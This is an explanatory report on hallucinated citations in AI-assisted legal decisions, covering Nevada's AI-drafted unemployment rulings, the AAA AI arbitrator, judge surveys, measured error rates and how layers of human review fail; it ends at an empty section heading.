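# Human Review and Automated Hallucination Detection in AI-Based Legal Decisions

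## What are AI-based legal decision systems, and who checks their output?

An AI-based legal decision system is software that does part of the work of deciding legal cases for a court, a public agency or an arbitrator. It may only search for earlier judgments on a point, or it may write a complete ruling, ready for signature. The newest systems use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a request. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) compared two international reports on legal technology and found generative AI in legal research, drafting, decision support, advice to the public and online dispute resolution, with the least use in the last.

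The trouble with these models is that they can produce legal hallucinations, meaning output that invents a legal authority or a fact, or that attributes to a real source something it does not say. The traditional safeguard is a reviewer, meaning the judge, clerk, caseworker or lawyer who checks the output before it takes legal effect. Having a reviewer does not guarantee human oversight, which is a person's power and practical ability to understand, check, correct or reject the output. A referee with four minutes per file, for example, has the power but may lack the ability. Software can also do some of the checking. A detector is a program that flags AI output, or text filed by a party, as probably false or unsupported. Whether a detector can replace the reviewer or only help depends on which errors it has to find and the kind of decision being made.

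### One appeal, from filing to decision

Suppose a hotel worker in Nevada leaves her job and claims unemployment benefits, but the state agency denies her claim because it concludes that she quit without good cause. She appeals. A referee, an agency employee who acts much like a judge, holds a hearing where she and her former employer present evidence and testimony. The referee then has 30 days to issue a written decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes this procedure.

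AI can enter this case at five points:

- Research: a tool searches for statutes and earlier decisions on what counts as good cause.
- Summary: it condenses the hearing transcript and the exhibits.
- Checking of requirements: it compares the facts with each condition that the law sets for the benefit.
- Draft reasons: it writes the text of the decision.
- Proposed outcome: it recommends that the referee grant, deny or modify the claim.

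The kind of error depends on where AI enters the process. A research tool may return a case that does not exist. A summary may leave out the text message in which the worker complained about her shifts, and a citation check would not catch the omission because nothing in the summary is false. A draft may cite a real decision for a proposition it does not support, an error called content misrepresentation. The later AI enters the process, the more of the earlier work the referee has to redo to check its output.

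Courts also receive AI-generated text in the parties' filings, so a judge who never uses an AI tool may still have AI output in the case file. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

### A person writes and AI assists

When an official uses AI output but makes the decision, lawyers call this decision support. In its lightest form, the official also does the writing, and the software only searches, summarises or edits. Most of the AI use that American federal judges report is of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and got 112 responses.

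More than 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common tool was the AI research function in Westlaw, a commercial legal database (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). 30.0% said they used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, 4.5% to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". The last figure represents two judges, and their survey answers do not show how much either of them checked the output.

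The decimals in these numbers overstate their precision. With a sample of 112, the sampling error is roughly nine percentage points either way, before any bias from who chose to answer, and only six appeals judges responded. The answers also conflict. In a later question, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had already named a tool they used at least rarely. The share of judges who use AI is therefore somewhere between about half and a little over 60%, depending on the question. The survey doesn't cover state courts or agencies such as the one in Nevada.

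The survey is less clear about who checks the output. Judges reported more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and some wrote that they did not know whether their staff used AI. About a third of judges permit it, 20.4% formally prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Most either had not been offered AI training by court administrators or were not sure whether they had. A judge who does not know that a clerk's memo began as AI output has no particular reason to look up every case in it.

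### AI drafts and a person approves each case

Here the software drafts the decision and an official signs it. This is still decision support, at least formally, because the official can reject the draft.

Nevada's unemployment agency has built such a system with Google. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the Zoom hearing, and the AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law. The referee then receives a recommended decision to verify and must sign off on the ruling. Claimants do not have to consent to the use of AI in their appeal.

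According to The Nevada Independent, the contract requires a 90% success rate, as judged by state workers. At that rate, the referee would get a wrong draft in one appeal out of ten. The target may also miss some hallucinations, because a ruling can reach the right result based on the wrong law. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited an incorrect Nevada law, and it failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both problems had been fixed.

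Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. An agency spokesperson said human review would take another 10 to 30 minutes. A simple appeal could therefore take longer with the tool than without it, but the tool could save hours on a complicated one if the referee does not go back through the whole record. State senator Skip Daly doubted the savings for this reason. He also worried that staff would get comfortable with the tool and show what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

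It is unclear how far the system is in use. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed that the assistant had already cut decision times by up to 75%. Yet the agency was still preparing to launch it the following spring. Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), an Associated Press version of a Nevada Independent story, is dated 10 March, and the original story said use was expected "in the coming weeks". The 75% is therefore better read as a promotional figure than as a record of live appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an undated opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says that the agency has since rolled out the tool, which is weak evidence that it is live.

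Private arbitration, in which parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, has a more elaborate version. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the developers trained the model on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, that dedicated rules took effect on 18 February 2026, and that both parties must opt in. The AI also chooses which human arbitrator on the AAA's roster will review its output.

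The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process in which the parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and comment on it. The AI also drafts a proposed award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft award. They can therefore catch errors in the summaries, such as a misread invoice or a garbled account of a case they cited, but only the human arbitrator can catch a misdescribed precedent in the draft award before the award becomes binding. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting deficiencies.

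No finished case had tested that arrangement as of early 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm newsletter, noted that the system had issued no award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to go first. The AAA advertises 20–25% faster resolution and savings of 35% or more, but these figures did not originate in decided disputes. It was already quoting them from "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch.

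### A person sees some cases, or none

An agency can save more time by having its staff review only part of the caseload. Reviewing a random sample is a good way to estimate how often the system errs, but it does little to protect any particular claimant. Nevada's design does not do this, but its 90% target can be used to illustrate the problem. If the AI decided 1,000 appeals, the target would allow it to get 100 wrong. A referee who read a random one in twenty would see, on average, five of the wrong rulings, and the other 95 would take effect.

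With flagging, software picks out the cases that look doubtful and sends only those to a human referee. If it flags 80 of 100 wrong rulings and the referee corrects all 80, 20 get through. The result depends on the flags as well as the referee. Any ruling not sent to the referee is an automated decision, meaning it takes effect without a person judging the individual case. An agency that says it has a human in the loop may therefore be making automated decisions most of the time.

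In the most automated systems, no person reviews any case before the decision takes effect. The hotel worker is the first person to read the reasons for her refusal when she opens her letter. If the reasons cite a decision that does not exist, she has to discover that herself, probably without a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription, and then appeal again. Whether the law allows an agency to work this way is a separate question from whether the software could do it.

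### Why a language model produces false citations

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the text so far, and selects one. Gultekin-Várkonyi attributes legal fabrication to developers training these models to predict tokens, a task on which a fluent sentence can score well whether or not it is true.

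Legal citations are especially easy to fake by accident because their form is so regular. "*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338" lists two parties, volume 15 of the Federal Reporter's third series, and page 1338. A model that has processed thousands of such strings can fill in each part with something plausible, and generating the text doesn't require it to look anything up. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was, and a single anecdote can't show how often this happens.

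Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy for invented cases. Before the model writes, a search program looks through a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments, and adds the passages that best match the question to the model's input. The model then answers from those passages. Invented cases become rarer because the model can copy a citation from a real document instead of composing one.

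RAG does not eliminate fake cases, and it is less effective against other errors. The search may fetch a judgment from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overruled. It may also find nothing useful, and the model may answer anyway. Even with the right judgment, the model must put the holding (the point of law that the court decided) into its own words and can get it wrong. Jaitley and colleagues similarly say of legal research tools in general that access to case databases helps prevent fake cases, but mistakes such as a wrong summary of a holding are harder to eliminate. With RAG, a larger share of the errors therefore tends to be ones that a quick lookup would not expose.

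### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations they found in American court filings into five types. A pincite is the exact page or paragraph of a source that a citation points to.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case |
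| Case name mismatch | The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Incorrect pincite | The case is right, but the page does not support the point | A citation to page 514 of a volume becomes a citation to page 511 |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words do not appear in the case | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves", in a sentence that the decision does not contain |
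| Content misrepresentation | The case exists but does not support the proposition | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the case does not discuss |

Four of the examples come from real filings. Liu and colleagues made the pincite example by altering a genuine brief, for a test set they used to evaluate detectors.

The types of error differ in what it takes to catch them. A reviewer can expose a non-existent citation or a mismatched name by typing the reference into a database. Checking a quotation requires the full text of the judgment, and checking a pincite requires a copy with the original page numbers. Catching content misrepresentation requires a person or system that can read and understand the judgment. The errors also differ in their consequences. Swapping one synonym in a quotation may leave the stated law unchanged, while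 misrepresenting a holding can lead to the hotel worker's appeal being decided on a rule that no court ever laid down. One citation can contain several of these errors.

The list covers case citations, mostly in briefs, but a decision system can fail in other ways. Neither fault Nevada found in testing fits the list well, because citing the wrong statute is a mistake about which law applies and skipping documents is an omission. A detector built around the five types could pass a draft ruling that had both problems.

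### How to score a detector

Some judges already have software of this kind. One told Jaitley and colleagues about using WestCheck, a Westlaw product, to verify citations. Another said staff occasionally used a Westlaw tool to identify briefs written by AI. Identifying AI-written briefs is different from detecting errors, because both AI and people can write accurate or inaccurate briefs.

Three measures describe how well a detector works, and a small example shows how they are related. A detector checks a file of 100 citations, 10 of which are false. It flags 12 citations, of which eight are false and four are sound.

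- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to catch, which is one minus recall: 2 of 10, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors: 8 of 12, or about 67%.

A reviewer who trusts the detector reads 12 citations instead of 100, wastes some time on four of them, and lets two false ones through. Simple accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because the detector classifies 94 of the 100 citations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly.

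Precision also depends on how common errors are in the file. Suppose the same detector checks 100 citations, of which only two are false. If it still catches eight errors in ten and wrongly flags four sound citations in every 90, it will on average flag 1.6 false citations and 4.4 sound ones. Its recall is unchanged, but its precision drops to about 27%, and a reviewer who finds that roughly three flags in four are false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Liu and colleagues put errors into half of their brief excerpts to get a balanced test, and 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in their full set, about a quarter, are false. A detector tested on that set would have lower precision on a file where false citations are rarer.

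Overall recall can also hide which types of error a detector misses. Suppose the eight citations the detector caught were all to non-existent cases, and the two it missed both misrepresented a case's content. Its overall recall is 80%, but its recall is 100% for non-existent cases and zero for misrepresented ones.

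## How often do legal AI tools invent or misstate the law?

Published rates of legal hallucination range from almost zero to 88%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted: some counted citations to cases that don't exist, while others counted answers with at least one unsupported statement. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of the research, adds that studies appear slowly, cover different tasks and test particular tools at a single point in time. They mostly test answers to research questions or the kinds of documents that parties file. None of the rates in this section comes from draft rulings like those in the Nevada appeals.

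### Eight generations of ChatGPT

The best comparison over time comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each version was the default for free users at the time, so people without lawyers would probably have used these models. The prompts asked for documents similar to real filings in which courts had found AI fabrications. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions.

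About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the first GPT-4o models in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but its cause is less clear. Citing more obscure cases doesn't seem to explain the increase, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate.

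All of these rates are lower bounds. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number, so they did not count it when GPT-5.1 cited a real case for a rule that does not appear in it. A real case can also be summarized correctly and still be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. A genuine California decision on "good cause" for quitting might fail that test in a Nevada appeal, and confirming that the case exists would not reveal the problem.

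Even if the error rate stays constant, reviewers can have more work because newer models put more citations into each document. If 6.57% of citations are false and errors are independent, a brief with 10 citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a brief with 20 has a 74% chance. Real errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures. The reviewer of the longer brief also has twice as many cases to check, and fewer of them are familiar. Other courts had cited the typical case in the GPT-3.5 documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case in one GPT-4o model's documents.

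### Answers to legal questions

The highest rates come from an older test. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports hallucination rates on these questions of 58% for ChatGPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One task was to state a case's main holding given only its citation and year. That is much harder than producing a citation that exists, so the 58% is not comparable with the 1.23% for GPT-4o.

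Dahl and colleagues scored that task by comparing two of a model's answers about a holding with each other, without checking either against the judgment. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand in Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination. They were assembling a test set, not estimating a rate, but the result suggests that the models really were bad at this task.

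Commercial legal research tools should do better, because they use RAG. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in *Hallucination-Free?*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports the resulting hallucination rate as 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free. These errors include wrong answers and answers that cite a source that doesn't support them. The tools have presumably changed since then, but they are still not safe to use unchecked. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes an April 2026 case, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The appeals court wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

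The most detailed measurement since then covers systems that researchers built themselves. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems, pairing each of four language models with two search methods. BM25 matches keywords, and E5 matches passages by meaning. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference material contradicted it or didn't support it. A true statement that the reference material omits would therefore count as an error.

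Das and colleagues then retested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| System | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
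| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Das and colleagues call BM25 with GPT-5 the most robust system and say that the expert's questions reproduced the main trends. That is true of the small Llama model, which did badly throughout, but not of GPT-5. On the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 went from 8.3% on the benchmark to 33.8% on the expert's questions. The older GPT-4 beat it on both sets of expert questions, so an agency that had chosen its tool by the benchmark would have picked the wrong one for this expert.

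Long answers explain part of the GDPR result. With BM25, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one, and half of those contained just one. In those cases, a reviewer has to find one bad claim among about 17 good ones.

Error rates also vary with the type of question. Most of the benchmark questions asked for general legal research, such as explaining a rule and its conditions. On these, the share of answers with an error ranged from 20.6% to 46.6% for the GDPR and from 10.2% to 39.4% for the civil code. A few questions contained a false premise. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. A good answer has to reject the premise, but many systems answered as if it were true.

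The benchmark had only 13 such questions, and BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on any of them. The expert wrote many more, and the same system made errors on those in 30.8% of its GDPR answers and 32.3% of its civil code answers. This may be the most relevant result for courts and agencies, because parties often get the law wrong in their filings. If the hotel worker's employer misstates the notice she owed, a drafting tool could repeat the mistake as if it were the law.

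Das and colleagues also labelled each question by the kind of user who might ask it: a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. In general, they found fewer hallucinations on expert questions, perhaps because those are more precise. But the effect depends heavily on the model. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama made errors in 26.2% of answers to expert questions, 72.4% of answers to civil officer questions and 80.0% of answers to citizen questions. With GPT-5 the order reversed, and the rates were 11.7%, 3.5% and 2.9%. Some of these groups are small (29 civil officer questions on the civil code), so the results don't establish that GPT-5 is safe for caseworkers.

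An inconsistency in the data gives reason to doubt the exact percentages. The paper also reports a "strict" rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. By the paper's definitions, the strict rate can't be higher than the ordinary rate, because every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one. Yet for E5 with GPT-4 on the expert's GDPR questions, the ordinary rate is 4.2% and the strict rate is 18.3%. Das and colleagues don't explain this. The finding that errors remain common with RAG probably still holds, but the 4.2% figure may be wrong.

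### Newer models

The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 in the ChatGPT experiment and GPT-5 in the RAG study. By late 2026, neither was among the strongest available. Newer measurements cover a narrower kind of error.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, tested 33 models. It counts a citation as hallucinated if the law or the cited section does not exist. The best models almost never invented a citation, even when they answered from memory. When given a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two open DeepSeek models had hallucination rates at or near zero. Several small open models still invented around a fifth of the sections they cited, mainly because they rarely or never used the tool. Extra training on legal material lowered one model's rate from memory only slightly, from 14.9% to 11.1%.

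This is good evidence that the strongest models have nearly stopped inventing Thai statutes. It is weaker evidence about case law, where there are far more authorities to confuse, and it doesn't show whether the cited section supports the answer. Outside law, UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models also rarely or never cited non-existent academic sources, though the analysis had not been peer reviewed.

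Any such rate also depends on the database used to check citations, because a real case missing from it looks like an invented one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) tested this by checking the same AI-written text against two versions of one national court registry. The share of citations that appeared to be hallucinated fell from 15–21% with the May 2026 version to 0.1–1.1% with a version rebuilt ten weeks later, and the ranking of the four AI systems also changed. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by using Westlaw as well as the free archive, and *NitiBench+* leaves out citations that its collection of laws can't confirm or rule out.

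### What court records can and cannot show

Court decisions offer a different kind of evidence because they record errors that people actually filed. The main collection, *AI Hallucination Cases* by the Paris legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

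Sources disagree about whether these records show a growing problem. Liu and colleagues write that filings with fabricated citations are "growing steadily". Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) also reports acceleration, with 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 against 526 in all of 2025. But Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

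Both readings fit the same data. There were far more cases in 2026 than in 2025, but the number fell during 2026. Liu and colleagues merged Charlotin's records with their own when the total was a little over 1,000, so they could not have seen most of the decline. Their graph also plots a running total, which can't go down. Charlotin's figures are the better guide to the trend in late 2026.

Whether the underlying errors fell is harder to say. A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. All three steps can change while the number of errors stays the same:

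- Publicity about sanctions makes opposing lawyers look harder, which raises the count.
- Judges who are tired of the problem may ignore a fake case without mentioning it, which lowers the count.
- Decisions come weeks or months after the filing, and Charlotin finds some of them later still, so the most recent quarters are likely to grow.
- Lawyers who run a citation checker before filing will remove invented cases but may leave misrepresented ones.

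Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Fabricated cases are the easiest of these to prove, so misrepresentations probably make up more than 26% of all errors, documented or not.

The count of documented cases cannot be turned into an error rate. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides about 955 documented American cases by roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023 and gets one in 41,000, but it concedes that the count includes only errors that someone caught. The 40 million also includes every case in which nobody used AI, so the result would be far too low as an error rate for AI-assisted filings even if courts caught every error. Error rates for particular tools cannot be calculated either, because nobody knows how many filings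 each tool helped to write. Many records also don't identify the tool. Vaquill examined 587 American entries involving lawyers and found that 466 did not name one. Among the 117 that did, about 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

The database has few entries about the people who decide cases. Of its 1,492 American entries in October 2026, Vaquill found only about 20 that involved neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those 20 include expert witnesses and prosecutors as well as judges. Courts and agencies may make fewer of these errors than parties do. Fewer people may also be in a position to catch them, because no opposing lawyer can respond to a false citation in a ruling before the ruling takes effect.

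## Why does an invented authority do more harm when fewer people check?

A false citation in a party's brief usually has to get past several people before it affects anyone's rights. The author should check it before filing. The opposing party has the best motive to look it up, because a fake case embarrasses the side that cited it. A law clerk may check it while preparing the file, and the judge may check it before relying on it. If the loser appeals, a higher court has a final chance to check it.

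English courts make lawyers personally responsible for the first check. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court wrote that lawyers must check AI research they rely on even when someone else did it, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

Fewer people check a ruling drafted by AI. The hotel worker in Nevada sees the ruling only after the referee has signed it, so she can't object to the draft. If the agency stopped having a referee read each draft, the appeal would be the only check left.

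### Counting the errors that get through

The expected number of errors that survive every check is

N × p × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where N is the number of decisions, p is the share with a material error (one that matters to the result or to the legal reasons), and each m is the miss rate of one check. The miss rates have to be conditional. For example, m₂ is the share that the second check misses among the errors that the first check has already missed.

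Suppose a hypothetical agency issues 10,000 decisions a year, and 3% of its drafts, or 300, contain a material error. If each check misses 40% of the errors that reach it, one check leaves 120 errors, two leave 48, three leave about 19 and four leave about 8. Going from four checks to two therefore leaves about six times as many errors, even though the drafts are no worse. To make up for the two lost checks, the drafting tool would have to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

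Four checks will rarely do as well as this, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose 150 of the 300 errors are invented cases, which each check misses 10% of the time, and the other 150 are misrepresentations of real cases, which each check misses 70% of the time. The first check still misses 40% overall. But most of the errors it lets through are misrepresentations, so the second check misses 62.5% of what reaches it, and the fourth misses almost 70%.

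| Number of checks | Errors left if each check misses 40% | Errors left if half the errors are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| One | 120 | 120 |
| Two | 48 | 75 |
| Three | 19 | 52 |
| Four | 8 | 36 |

Almost all of the 36 errors left after four checks are misrepresentations. If every reviewer always missed the same kind of error, extra checks would not help catch it. If four clerks each look up a citation in Westlaw and confirm only that the case exists, none of them has checked whether it supports the point. One person reading the judgment would add more than a fifth clerk repeating the search.

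### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

Several reviewers can also miss the same error because each trusts the one before. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) described how this happened at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales. The CPS was acting for the Romanian authorities in an extradition appeal.

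The appeal turned on whether a combined prison sentence for several offences could meet the four-month minimum for extradition. On 3 June 2025 the CPS filed a document that cited *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland* in support of counting the combined sentence. Neither case exists. The CPS later said that they probably came from AI. They got past several people:

- The CPS's reviewing lawyer did not properly check the document before it went to the court.
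- On 12 June a junior barrister for the Romanian side repeated both cases in a second document.
- The court then considered whether to let the appeal go ahead, with the submissions in front of it, and did not notice.
- In early February 2026, shortly before the hearing, the junior barrister could not find the cases and told the CPS. The lawyers on the other side searched the usual databases and raised the same problem soon afterwards.

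These false citations were the easiest kind of error to catch, yet they lasted eight months. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks such cases, on one likely reason: later readers "may assume the material has already been checked" because it appears more than once. If he is right, copying a false citation into a second document makes everyone who reads it afterwards more likely to miss the error.

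The case also had an unusual extra check, because the court sent the parties a draft of the judgment before publishing it. Sweeting's draft repeated an incorrect statement by the CPS that its own barristers had not noticed the fake cases until the other side raised them. After the draft was circulated, the mistake came to light, and the CPS corrected its account and apologised. Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator don't get the chance to see the draft award and correct it before it becomes binding.

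The invented cases had no effect on the result, because both sides knew about them before the hearing. They also supported a rule already found in a genuine 2008 decision, *Pilecki v Poland*, which Sweeting relied on to dismiss the appeals. An invented case can therefore be cited for a correct statement of law, and that kind of error arguably doesn't belong in p. It still wastes time, and a reader who can't find the case has to research the rule from scratch to know whether it is real.

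### Losing a check without removing anyone

Checking can also weaken when the same number of people have more to read. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) describes proper review as possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of documents, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. When the work exceeds that total, reviewers must skip some documents or skim all of them.

Suppose a proper review takes half an hour in the invented agency. The 10,000 drafts need 5,000 hours, but the reviewers have only 2,500. If they read half of the drafts properly and sign the rest unread, they miss 210 of the 300 errors instead of 120, which raises their miss rate from 40% to 70%.

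The agency's records would show the opposite of what happened. Its reviewers would report 90 errors instead of 180, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI had improved. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and that the number they observe depends on how well they check.

A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily solve this. If the error rate fell from 3% to 2% while the number of decisions doubled to 20,000, reviewers would have 400 errors to catch instead of 300. Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year and review capacity doubles once but doesn't grow otherwise, the point at which reviewers fall behind comes 2.6 years later.

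Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis, so it can't predict when a particular court or agency will fall behind. The best evidence he cites comes from patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones on average. Examining patents is similar to checking an AI draft, but not the same.

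The argument also applies only to errors that no automated check can settle. Software can look up whether a case exists, so the argument applies better to misrepresented cases than to invented ones. It also assumes that outsiders can keep adding work, as they can with court filings. An agency that uses AI to draft decisions in a stable number of appeals has more control over its workload, but it can still create the same problem by cutting the time allowed for each file.

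### When the error is in the decision

A false citation in a ruling helps to decide the case, while one in a brief is part of one side's argument. The hotel worker goes without her benefits even if the precedent cited in her refusal doesn't exist, and she has to act to change that. She also has less reason to doubt the citation, because the referee who signed the refusal had no obvious stake in misleading her.

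Errors in rulings can spread in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose a court relies on an invented case for a rule, and a lawyer later cites that court's ruling for the same rule. The ruling is real and does state the rule, so the lawyer's citation passes both an existence check and a comparison with its source. To find the error, someone would also have to check the citations inside the ruling.

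The hotel worker, who probably has no lawyer, also has little time to find the error. She would have 11 days to appeal the referee's decision to the Board of Review, the next level. In that time she would have to suspect that an official document cites a case that doesn't exist, or find some other reason to appeal.

Courts have already issued rulings with such errors. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. According to Gultekin-Várkonyi, the opinion contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings, a case that apparently never existed and statements the defendants had not made. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named people who were not parties to the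 case and quoted words that the law does not contain.

Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges said their chambers had released a draft before the usual review.

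So the errors in these chambers got through because the reviewers never reviewed the drafts. In the formula, a skipped check has a miss rate of 100%, however good it would have been. An agency that calculates its safety from a reviewer's test performance also needs to know how often drafts go out without review.

The parties caught the errors instead. Gultekin-Várkonyi credits Neals with finding them himself, but CorMedix's lawyers had written to the court about them before he withdrew the opinion. In Mississippi, the state attorney general's office questioned the order within days. A state government and a company with a large law firm are much better placed to check a ruling than most people who receive one.

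In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, a court order based on fake cases stood until the appeal. The trial court had refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce, relying on two cases that don't exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common in American state courts. When she pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief that cited more of them. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that AI had generated the fake cases but could not confirm it.

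The trial judge in Georgia was in much the same position as a Nevada referee with an AI draft. In both settings, the official receives a finished document and only has to sign it. The Georgia judge had some reason for caution because the draft came from one of the parties, but a referee doesn't have that reason when the draft comes from the agency's own system.

### The prosecutor's invented precedent

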